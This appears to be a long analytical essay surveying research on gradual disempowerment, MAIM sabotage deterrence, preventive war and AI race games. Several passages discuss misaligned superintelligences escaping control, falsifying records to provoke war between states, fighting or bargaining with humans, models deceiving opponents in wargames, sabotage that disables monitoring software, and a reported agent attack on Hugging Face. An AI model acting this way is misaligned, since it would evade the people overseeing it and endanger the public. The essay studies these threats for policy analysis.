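*Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, compares a government funded by AI companies to one funded by oil, such as Saudi Arabia's, Oman's or Venezuela's. It claims that most citizens of these countries are in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Described accurately, those two countries support the theory better, because they can afford to look after their citizens while giving them little say in government, and a country rich from AI could do the same. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was already a democracy when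 it discovered the oil and has remained one. This gives some support to the paper's recommendation that governments tax AI use before they stop depending on workers.

The argument about culture is more original. In the past, a society whose beliefs made its people sick, idle or unwilling to have children became poorer and weaker, which limited how harmful its beliefs could get. A society that runs on machines would not have this protection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is otherwise critical of the paper, accepts this point but adds that people would still decide what to watch, read and buy. Those who let AI-made entertainment ruin their lives would visibly do badly, and others would presumably copy people who were doing well.

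AI systems that obey their owners could still influence what people want, because people's tastes depend partly on what they watch. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, which shares an author with *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that economic remedies generally ignore where human preferences come from. If AI systems make most of the films, jokes and political slogans that children grow up with, they will influence what those children later count as doing well.

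### Measuring delegation

AI laboratories are a good place to look for early delegation, since they have the best systems and strong competitors. Rendall and colleagues point to how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Researchers could measure this delegation by the share of code that AI writes, or the share of code changes that still need a person.

Such figures would be weak evidence about control on their own. A person who approves a code change may have redesigned it or only glanced at it. A company can also delegate thousands of small tasks while its staff make every important decision. The figures also wouldn't show whether the company could go back to working without AI.

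*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, makes a similar distinction for individuals. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice loses power only if the advice distorts their view of reality or leads them to act against their own values. The study also predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI systems before they compete with AI systems alone. If so, people will probably stay heavily involved in the early stages, whether or not Kulveit and colleagues are right about later ones.

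It would be more informative to know how often human reviewers overrule an AI system, and whether they are right when they do. Companies could also run drills in which they switch off their systems for a week and see what stops working.

### Would obedient systems warn their owners?

An obedient superintelligence should be able to foresee a loss of control at least as well as Critch or Kulveit can, and would tell its owner if asked. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes this as a serious problem for the theory. Only a few countries and perhaps a few dozen people control the leading AI projects. They deal with one another repeatedly, and their AI systems could help them negotiate and enforce an agreement. Since they all want to keep their power, it is unclear why they would compete so hard that they all lost it.

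The example of the shipping companies supports this reply up to a point. Suppose the two companies make their choice every year, and each promises to keep human approval until the other delegates, after which it will delegate forever. A company that breaks the agreement gets 70 in the first year and 50 in every later year, instead of 60 every year. A company should therefore keep the agreement if it cares about each year at least half as much as the one before, which most companies do. However, this works only if each company can see what the other is doing and survives long enough to respond. If a single year's lead would drive the other out of business for good, the threat to retaliate won't deter anyone. The leaders of rival states may reasonably fear that superintelligence would give somebody such a lead.

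Leaders might also not want to hear the warning. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines this happening in a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, so companies invest less in honesty. People who delegate the most become rich and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some users still want truthful systems and can buy them, but other people take their warnings as an insult. The systems in this scenario don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned, since they pursue pointless goals of their own when they can get away with it.

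Ordinary people might also have AI systems to represent them, but in a dispute with a large corporation, the corporation could afford to run a much more powerful system. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that this is worse than facing a company with better lawyers, because those lawyers are human and you might outsmart them. Corporations also lose a lot of information as it passes between employees, and AI systems would remove much of this handicap. The post still supports personal representatives, but argues that people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. A commenter suggested that such a state could give every citizen an equally capable representative and have all the representatives debate in a kind of enormous parliament.

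In that case we would be relying on the state again, and voters may still control it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could direct money to people who lose their jobs. This is true, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether governments would continue to respond to voters they no longer needed. One answer is to give citizens something a later government would find hard to take away. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal to give everyone a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, with limits on how soon they could sell it. Such property would help as long as courts protected it.

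The slow pace is also some comfort, because people who see their influence shrinking over twenty years have time to try remedies, which they might not have in a sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes theories of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. A financial crash or a political backlash could stop delegation to AI for years. But the problem could become harder to fix once the people who used to do the work have retired.

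### Who would keep control?

Perhaps these accounts describe extreme inequality rather than a loss of human control. If AI systems earn all the income but people own the systems, people still receive all of it, though most may go to a few people. Governments could also tax the systems' earnings heavily. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is no competitive reason for AI systems to own property, because an owner can let a system make money unsupervised and keep the profits. Its guess is that a world in which obedient systems leave every human powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe due to misalignment. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt doubts that enormous numbers of people would die simply because their labor had lost its value.

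People outside the small group of owners would have no influence whether the owners controlled the AI or no human did, so the difference may not matter much to them. It does matter for the argument about superintelligence, because owners who could still redirect the machines could also decide to share power, or have it taken from them. Such a world would be a tyranny or an oligarchy in which humans still controlled AI.

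Whether even the owners would keep control depends mainly on how much it costs them to stay in charge. Imagine two countries with economies of equal size, both growing by 20 percent a year. If the first gives up 10 percent of its economy once to make sure its systems are obedient, it will still have 47 percent of the two countries' combined output from then on. But if staying in charge reduces its growth to 15 percent every year, its share will fall to 40 percent after ten years and 11 percent after fifty.

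If systems obey reliably, keeping control of them should take close to a one-time effort. An obedient system can do everything that a reckless competitor's system does, at the same speed, and hand over the results when its owner asks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that in the worst case leaders could wait in a bunker while their systems competed, then come out and enjoy the winnings. If people instead have to check each new generation of systems for obedience, the checks will slow them down every time, and competitors who skip the checks will pull ahead.

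Competition among perfectly obedient systems seems more likely to take power from most people than from everyone. It becomes much more dangerous when obedience is imperfect or takes significant resources to verify, because owners who stop checking then gain an advantage over those who continue.

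## Would superintelligence make war between its holders more likely?

A government that falls behind in AI because it keeps checking its systems can attack its rival, unlike a shipping company. It may have the strongest reason to attack before anyone has a superintelligence, when an attack could still stop the rival from building one. Once both states have superintelligences, the chance of war depends largely on whether nuclear weapons still deter them and whether both governments still control their AI systems.

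Rendall and colleagues treat war as one of three dangers of an AI race, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI. They also say AI could make war less likely. Fast economic growth might leave states with less to fight over, and AI systems might help leaders avoid misjudging each other or make promises they could not break. But most of these benefits would come only after advanced AI arrived, and states may start to fear one another well before then.

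### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose states A and B are competing over power and wealth worth 1 in total. A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so a war now is worth 0.4 to A. But A expects B to build a superintelligence next year, which would cut A's chance of winning to 0.1. B could then get 0.8 by fighting (0.9 minus the 0.1 lost in the war) and would not settle for less, so A can expect at most 0.2 if it waits.

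Both states would be better off if B promised to leave A with 0.45 forever. However, nothing would make B keep that promise once it had a superintelligence. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In this model, A gains by attacking if

fall in A's chance of winning > A's cost of war + B's cost of war.

The fall here is 0.4, which is more than the two sides' combined losses from war of 0.2, so A attacks. If each side would lose 0.6 from war, as it might in a nuclear war, attacking is worth −0.1 to A, and A would be better off keeping the peace even if it got nothing. Nuclear weapons would also protect A later, as long as they still worked. B could get only 0.3 by fighting next year, so it might have to leave A with as much as 0.7.

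Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives historical examples of how fear of a rival becoming stronger can lead to an attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing strength. Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. If a state's chance of winning a war fell by 0.05 a year for eight years, each year's drop would harm it much less than fighting a war would. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that rational states may be able to avoid war during a gradual shift like this by bargaining. An intelligence explosion would give them much less time to bargain.

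Instead of starting a full war, A could bomb B's data centers and hope that B does not retaliate. Suppose that B's superintelligence would make A's nuclear weapons useless, so waiting is still worth only 0.2 to A. If the bombing works and no war follows, A keeps 0.5. This table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that A should accept.

| Value of nuclear war to A | Bombing is certain to work | Bombing works half the time |
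|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 33% |
| −1 | 20% | 11% |
| −10 | 2.9% | 1.4% |

The top row is probably unrealistic, because few leaders would consider nuclear war only slightly worse than domination by a rival. But leaders have taken large risks before. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of the Cuban missile crisis ending in war between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a state might again risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

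Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's program. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the program. Citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack, they say it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A war is more likely to start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already causes tension between the two countries.

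In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that the usual reasons for expecting restraint are weaker with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had many years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up ways to communicate. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a government that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might act on incomplete information.

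### Turning sabotage into deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, hope to use this temptation to attack to encourage restraint. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner dominance, and each would hold back because it expected the same treatment.

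The threatened attacks get more severe in steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival's AI projects are doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a project, for example by tampering with its training data.
3. Hackers openly attack data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the data centers.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that begins near the top of this list gives its rival a chance to back down before anybody fires a missile. MAIM's name resembles "mutual assured destruction", in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return, but MAIM does not rely on retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which attack a capability before it exists.

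MAIM is stable only if states can see what their rivals are doing and remain able to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which projects they would attack, make the steps of escalation clear, and avoid protecting their data centers so heavily that rivals panic. Building data centers far from cities would also help, because an attack would kill fewer people. Today's projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in enormous buildings that give off a lot of heat, and their security is poor.

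MAIM is meant to prevent loss of control as well as domination. If an American company is about to let AI systems design their successors with little supervision, China has reason to stop the company even if it trusts the American government completely. American allies would have the same reason.

### Red lines, visibility and speed

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be able to say clearly what it forbids, detect violations, and threaten a credible punishment that outweighs what the offender stands to gain. Abecassis argues that MAIM draws its line too late and in a place that rivals cannot see. He does not object to threats in general, and begins by recalling that Yudkowsky called in 2023 for states to be willing to bomb a data center that violated an international agreement.

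The main example of a forbidden project is one in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. But laboratories are likely to approach this gradually. If AI does 60 percent of a laboratory's research in March, 65 percent in April and 70 percent in May, it is hard to say in which month a rival should attack. Each step is too small to justify a war, a problem that Abecassis calls "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

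Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness. But a foreign government might not know that a laboratory had automated its research until months later, whereas a power cut affecting half the country is obvious when it happens.

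AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the difficulty of observing rivals' projects its central objection to MAIM. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a superintelligence. A state might also hide a project underground or divide it among many smaller sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think the heat and the size of the buildings would make hiding difficult for now, which is probably right for the largest projects. Hiding would become easier if better methods let developers use fewer chips.

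Even fairly accurate spying could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose that one large project in 20 is a real attempt at dominance. A state's spies identify 90 percent of the real attempts, but also raise a false alarm about 10 percent of the other projects. Only about a third of their warnings would be correct, so a government that attacked after every warning would hit about two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

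Rivals could make fewer mistakes if they allowed inspections, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to help persuade them to do so. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to know when to carry out its threat and may not know until it has the inspections that the threat was supposed to win. The state could make a threat unrelated to AI instead, but the other side would probably see that as blackmail.

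They also disagree about how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence. Suppose a state needs four weeks to notice that a rival has automated its research, two weeks to decide what to do and one week to attack. Seven weeks is fast enough if the rival needs six months to reach superintelligence, but not if it needs one month. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years. Abecassis thinks it could be much shorter, and would rather draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of very large data centers. Both are easier to see than automated research and happen much earlier. But the world would then have to give up or delay many useful AI systems that pose little danger.

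### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Sabotage may do less damage than the name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) suggests. The computer worm Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably reached only about 11 percent of those it could have affected. If a similar attack destroyed 11 percent of a project's chips, a training run that would have taken 100 days would take about 112. Developers also watch a model's performance closely during training and keep earlier versions, so they can usually go back to one from before the attack.

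In tabletop exercises that Abecassis observed, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Development slowed on both sides but never stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to delay AI progress rather than halt it permanently, and they warn that deterrence could lead to military escalation. Still, they see an advantage over an ordinary race, because each side slows the other. If loss of control is the main danger, a delay is valuable, provided that researchers can use the time.

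Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out another reason why a determined state might not give in. It would lose about as much by stopping its project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could reserve their threats for the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research. A state that avoided those methods would keep the rest of its AI program, so it would have something to lose. This answer seems right, but it makes MAIM depend even more on being able to tell from outside which methods a rival is using.

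A state might also be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believe this, they may prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States could make Chinese leaders more hesitant by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centers better. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

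Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or strikes. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict.

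| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a serious delay | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney's numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they imply a 40 percent chance that the United States will refuse to give in whenever China's attacks are serious enough to matter (see the third row). Some of those conflicts might go beyond hacking.

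MAIM could also make it harder for a builder to control its own system. Hackers who damage a model's training to weaken it might give it goals that nobody wanted, or disable the software that monitors it. Delaney suggests that China might be able to make the American military distrust American models just by claiming to have planted hidden instructions in them. He also notes that people who favor MAIM should want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what is happening. But weak security would make it easier to steal a dangerous system. One of MAIM's defenders, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, describes the theft of a model as a kind of sabotage because it reduces the gap between states. Theft might avert a preventive war, but it would leave two states holding the same system, with the same flaws.

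Some researchers at RAND prefer to reduce the fear of falling behind. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience. In the example of A and B, if A improved its defenses enough to raise its chance of winning next year from 0.1 to 0.3, it could expect up to 0.4 from a peaceful settlement. That is as much as it would get by attacking now, so it would have no need to attack. Better defenses would threaten B much less than sabotage would, but they might not be enough against a real superintelligence, and nobody could be sure beforehand.

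### Could one superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

If both states built superintelligences, it would be too late for either to stop the other from getting one, but each might still fear a surprise attack on its nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence works because some weapons would survive such an attack. China can hide missiles on trucks, for example, and the United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines.

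Rendall and colleagues describe the case that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. It might combine data from satellites, sensors and intercepted messages to find submarines and mobile launchers, or break into the systems that leaders use to order a launch. It might also design a missile defense that could stop any missiles that survived the attack. A state whose superintelligence could do all this could attack without fearing nuclear retaliation, and would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage even over another holder of superintelligence.

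Fearon doubts that superintelligence would let a state overcome nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues summarize his chapter in the Perry World House collection, *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*, as arguing that countermeasures could defeat such an effort even if a superintelligence planned it. They also cite him among those who point out that somebody has to manufacture even the most brilliant invention. A continental missile defense would require factories, launch sites and years of testing, all of which a rival could see and respond to.

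Delaney gives some examples of how hard it would be for a superintelligence to prevent nuclear retaliation. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, which makes them difficult to hack. A superintelligence might build tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, but it would be unlikely to reach every launcher, and dozens of warheads might still be available.

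The attacker would need to be almost perfect. If its rival has 500 warheads and the attacker wants a 90 percent chance that none of them lands, it needs about a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one. This assumes that the chances of stopping each warhead are independent. If the warheads all depended on the same communications system, a single flaw might disable them together, so a state that fears this should give its forces several independent ways to receive orders. AI could also make nuclear weapons easier to protect, by improving cyberdefense or by helping submarines avoid detection.

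The attacking government would also have to believe that its plan would work, and it could not rehearse the whole attack. Its superintelligence might advise that no enemy warhead would survive. But a misaligned superintelligence might not have the goal of protecting its owner's cities, and a war that destroyed its rival or weakened the humans who could switch it off might serve its goals. A government unsure of its system's goals would have good reason to distrust such advice.

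Fearon's case seems stronger for the first years after a superintelligence is built, when it would still need to turn its ideas into machines. His argument is less reassuring over several decades. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason for uncertainty, but not evidence that a superintelligence could find every submarine.

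States can act on a perceived danger even if they are wrong about it. If Chinese leaders thought an American system might soon disable their missiles, they might launch on weaker evidence of an attack, or give local commanders more freedom to fire. Some states might let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help ensure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive again.

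### Escalation at machine speed

Brundage describes a "flash war", which he compares to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. An American system might disconnect a Chinese satellite because it expected an attack. A Chinese system might interpret this as the start of a war and disable American radar, and the American system might then recommend a strike. If each response took a few seconds, the two presidents might not learn of the first incident until after the tenth. A hotline would be too slow unless they had arranged in advance for the systems to pause.

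War might be less likely if the machines judged opponents better than people do. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had earlier argued that AI was poorly suited to this because it lacked empathy and an understanding of context. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

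At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever made concessions or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than they made the opponent back down. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games with no fixed end than in games with a deadline.

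The models reasoned quite well about what their opponents believed and sometimes deliberately deceived them, so misunderstanding the game does not fully explain why they escalated. But Payne's games are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do in a real crisis. No one could die, every game began with a serious confrontation, and the models may have been imitating war stories and strategy books in their training data. A government could also train or instruct a system to be more cautious.

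The result about threats is more worrying for MAIM, which relies on threats to make a rival stop. Its supporters have in mind human leaders, who backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If leaders increasingly ask AI systems how to respond to sabotage, the advice they get may depend on how those systems react to threats. The effect of deadlines matters too, because a state would face one if it expected its rival to build a superintelligence in three months.

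### Threats from a state that may not control its system

Deterrence usually assumes that a government can carry out its threats and can also choose not to. If it may have lost control of its superintelligence, the second part is in doubt. A threat gives a rival a reason to obey only if obeying makes an attack less likely. Let D be the chance of an attack if the rival defies the threat and C the chance if it complies. If G is what it gains by defiance and L is what it loses in an attack, the threat works only when

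(D − C) × L > G.

Suppose that L is 1 and G is 0.5. If the system is under firm control, D might be 0.9 and C might be 0.05. Complying then reduces the danger by 0.85, which is more than G, so the rival should comply. But if the system might well attack regardless, so that C is 0.6, complying reduces the danger by only 0.3. That is less than G, so the rival does better to defy the threat, and it might even attack first.

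The economist Thomas Schelling noted that leaders sometimes deter each other by creating a danger that neither fully controls. A government might likewise make its rivals cautious by admitting that its AI could escalate a crisis without permission. This works only if the rivals can stay safe by avoiding a crisis. Avoiding one would not protect them from a misaligned superintelligence that was waiting for the best moment to attack.

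A threatened state may also have lost control of its AI. China could demand that the United States stop an American system from breaking into Chinese power stations, and threaten to bomb data centers if it did not. An American president who had lost control of the system could not comply, however frightening the threat was. They might ask China for help, but might be reluctant to admit how vulnerable their country was.

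It may be possible to deter the runaway system directly by threatening its data centers, chip factories and power supply, which it might care about unless it had copies elsewhere. The usual threats between states, such as a nuclear strike on Washington, would not deter a system that placed no value on the city. Other superintelligences could also threaten the system's infrastructure, which is one reason to think rivalry might provide some protection.

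### Attack or accident?

A government also has to know whom to deter. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an advanced AI system could imitate another country's methods and coding style, and ask whom a state should punish if a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator attacks it. In a nuclear war, by contrast, the victim can usually see where the missiles came from. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the fear of losing a project to sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who did it. That may be true of sabotage, but a state that loses its power grid to an attack still has to decide whether it is at war.

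Suppose Chinese investigators trace an attack on the grid to an American superintelligence. Before the attack, they thought the American government was four times as likely to order one as to lose control of a system that would launch one. Finding the system's code does not change those odds, because the same code would appear in either case. They should still think there is an 80 percent chance that the government ordered the attack. To change that estimate, they would need evidence about whether anyone ordered it.

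The American government could share its records and invite Chinese experts to examine them. But the government would have a reason to blame a runaway system even if it had ordered the attack itself, and the system might have falsified the records. An American denial would be easier to believe if the system had also attacked American targets, but a system trying to make the two countries fight would probably realize this and leave those targets alone.

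After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company and outside investigators had time to work out what had happened. If the agents had entered a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have had much less time to investigate and much less reason to believe OpenAI.

States could announce in advance that they would hold one another responsible for anything their AI systems did, even without orders. This would give every government a strong reason to keep its systems under control, and nobody could escape punishment by claiming an accident. But a real accident could then start a war that no government wanted. A better rule might be to demand an immediate shutdown and compensation, and retaliate only if the owner refused. That would work if the owner had been careless, but not if it had completely lost control and could not shut the system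 down.

### War between humans and AI

If no government ordered the attack, the enemy is the AI system itself. Goldstein uses the same theory of war to ask whether humans and AI systems would fight. The analysis covers AI systems about as powerful as humanity. It excludes much stronger systems because they would have little reason to bargain, so it applies best to a system that has escaped before becoming overwhelmingly powerful, or to one that other superintelligences are holding back.

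Suppose humans and an AI system are dividing resources worth 1, and a war would destroy 20 percent of them. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 0.4 is better for both than war. But if each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.56, and no division can give both that much. In this example, they will fight if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 percent.

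Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such overconfidence. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and scores on AI tests are weak evidence of who would win one. Each side may bluff. Humans may also assume that a machine could never really resist them, and so see no need to offer it anything.

The commitment problem could be even worse between humans and an AI system than between states, because the AI system might keep getting more powerful after it made a deal. Some of the most natural compromises would also change the balance of power. Humans who insisted on an off-switch could later use it to take back everything they had promised, and an AI system that insisted on a right to improve itself might soon be strong enough to ignore the agreement.

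Once a war began, both sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein represents their choices with this table, which lists the AI system's payoff first.

| | Humans limit the war | Humans fight without limits |
|---|---|---|
| **AI limits the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **AI fights without limits** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies often hold back by recognizing obvious limits, such as a river, a national border or a ban on poison gas. They may also spare each other's civilians because both have civilians to lose. An AI system might have no civilians and might be indifferent to gas. Goldstein mentions an old idea from the physicist Leo Szilard that could help, which is to publish a list of the retaliation each attack would bring. Humans could announce, for example, that they would destroy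 a particular cluster of computers for each city the AI system attacked.

A war against an AI system could draw in other states because of where the system runs. It may run in data centers inside cities, and a system that escaped from an American company might have copies in China. If the United States bombed the data centers running those copies without China's permission, it would be attacking China, which could lead to war between nuclear powers. China could avoid this by shutting down the copies itself, but it might want to study them first or doubt that they were dangerous.

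Goldstein also suggests giving each AI system a strong national identity, so that it would side with its country instead of with other AI systems. This would make it harder for superintelligences to unite against humans, as Yudkowsky expects them to, but it might also make them more willing to fight one another for their countries.

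## Would fear of losing control give rival states a reason to stop?

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence may race to build its own or attack the rival. But it could hold back if it also fears losing control of its own, because a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has little reason to build one first. Whether it would stop depends on how likely and how bad it thinks a loss of control would be, and on what it expects its rival to do.

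### A race-or-stop game

In this game, two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or stop. The numbers are only illustrative. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets −5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 2.5 on average. A loss of control reduces each state's payoff by C. Its probability is 0.3 if one state races and 0.4 if both do.

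| What a state gets if | Formula | C = 20 | C = 50 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival stops | 10 − 0.3C | 4 | −5 | −20 |
| It stops and its rival races | −5 − 0.3C | −11 | −20 | −35 |
| Both race | 2.5 − 0.4C | −5.5 | −17.5 | −37.5 |

At C = 20, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and each gets −5.5. If both stopped, each would get 0, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 50, each state does best by copying the other, so each stops if it expects the other to stop. At C = 100, stopping is better even if the rival races.

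The first change comes at C = 33 and the second at C = 75. Between those values, whether a state should stop depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to stop. At C = 50, it should stop if it thinks that likelihood is more than one-third. At C = 35, it would need to be 89 percent sure that its rival will stop.

A state stops alone at C = 100 only because joining the race would raise the risk by ten percentage points. If both states train their systems in much the same way, the systems may well fail together, and a second racer would add less risk. If it added only two points, a state would stop alone only if C exceeded 375. The shared flaws that make rival superintelligences poor protection against each other therefore also give a state less reason to stop alone.

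Governments act on their own estimates of the probabilities. A government that thought the danger was a tenth as likely, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.04, would change its behavior only if C were ten times as large.

### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model to dispute the common view that a moratorium on superintelligence must be against a state's interests. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both, while a state that pauses works more slowly but makes its system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and the uncertainty about who will win.

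Depending on these quantities and on C, the cost of a catastrophe, the states find themselves in one of four worlds:

- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, each pauses if it is confident that the other will.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The next table applies the model's formulas to a few cases. A cost of 1 means that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good.

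| Case | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Unequal states: the leader | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Unequal states: the laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the last two rows, the leader is ahead by slightly more than the boost a state gets from racing. If the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. A policy that widens America's lead might therefore make restraint easier for the United States and harder for China.

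These thresholds are low. Extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so by this model neither state should race. One reason states might still race is that a real pause would mean giving up more than the model's pause does. In the model, two states that both pause are still competing to build superintelligence, but with perfect safety, and one of them still wins. Under a real moratorium, nobody would win while it lasted. The model also shares two doubtful assumptions with *Racing to the Precipice*: that a slower pace can make a system completely safe, and that the race ends with the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might go on to build its own, which could change both the risk and the states' choices.

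Some argue that governments now consider losing control of AI more harmful than they used to. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November. The United States and Britain set up AI safety institutes. In polls, 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

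This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but weaker evidence about C, because a voter can worry about AI and worry even more about China having it first. Government policy has also been less steady than the list suggests. The list includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The Manhattan trap

Some Americans want a national project to build superintelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended such a project for AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the usual reasons for one but argues that they count against it.

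The case for racing assumes that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But if China knows this, it has reason to attack the American project or steal from it. Good American security would prevent theft but make an attack more tempting, and poor security would let China keep up through theft. It would be difficult for the United States to avoid this problem by hiding the project, because the project would be so large.

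A decisive advantage would also make loss of control more dangerous, since a system that can defeat any army can defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman add that loss of control would be more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up and nobody would get a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore suggests very fast improvement, which would leave researchers little time to check that their methods of control still worked.

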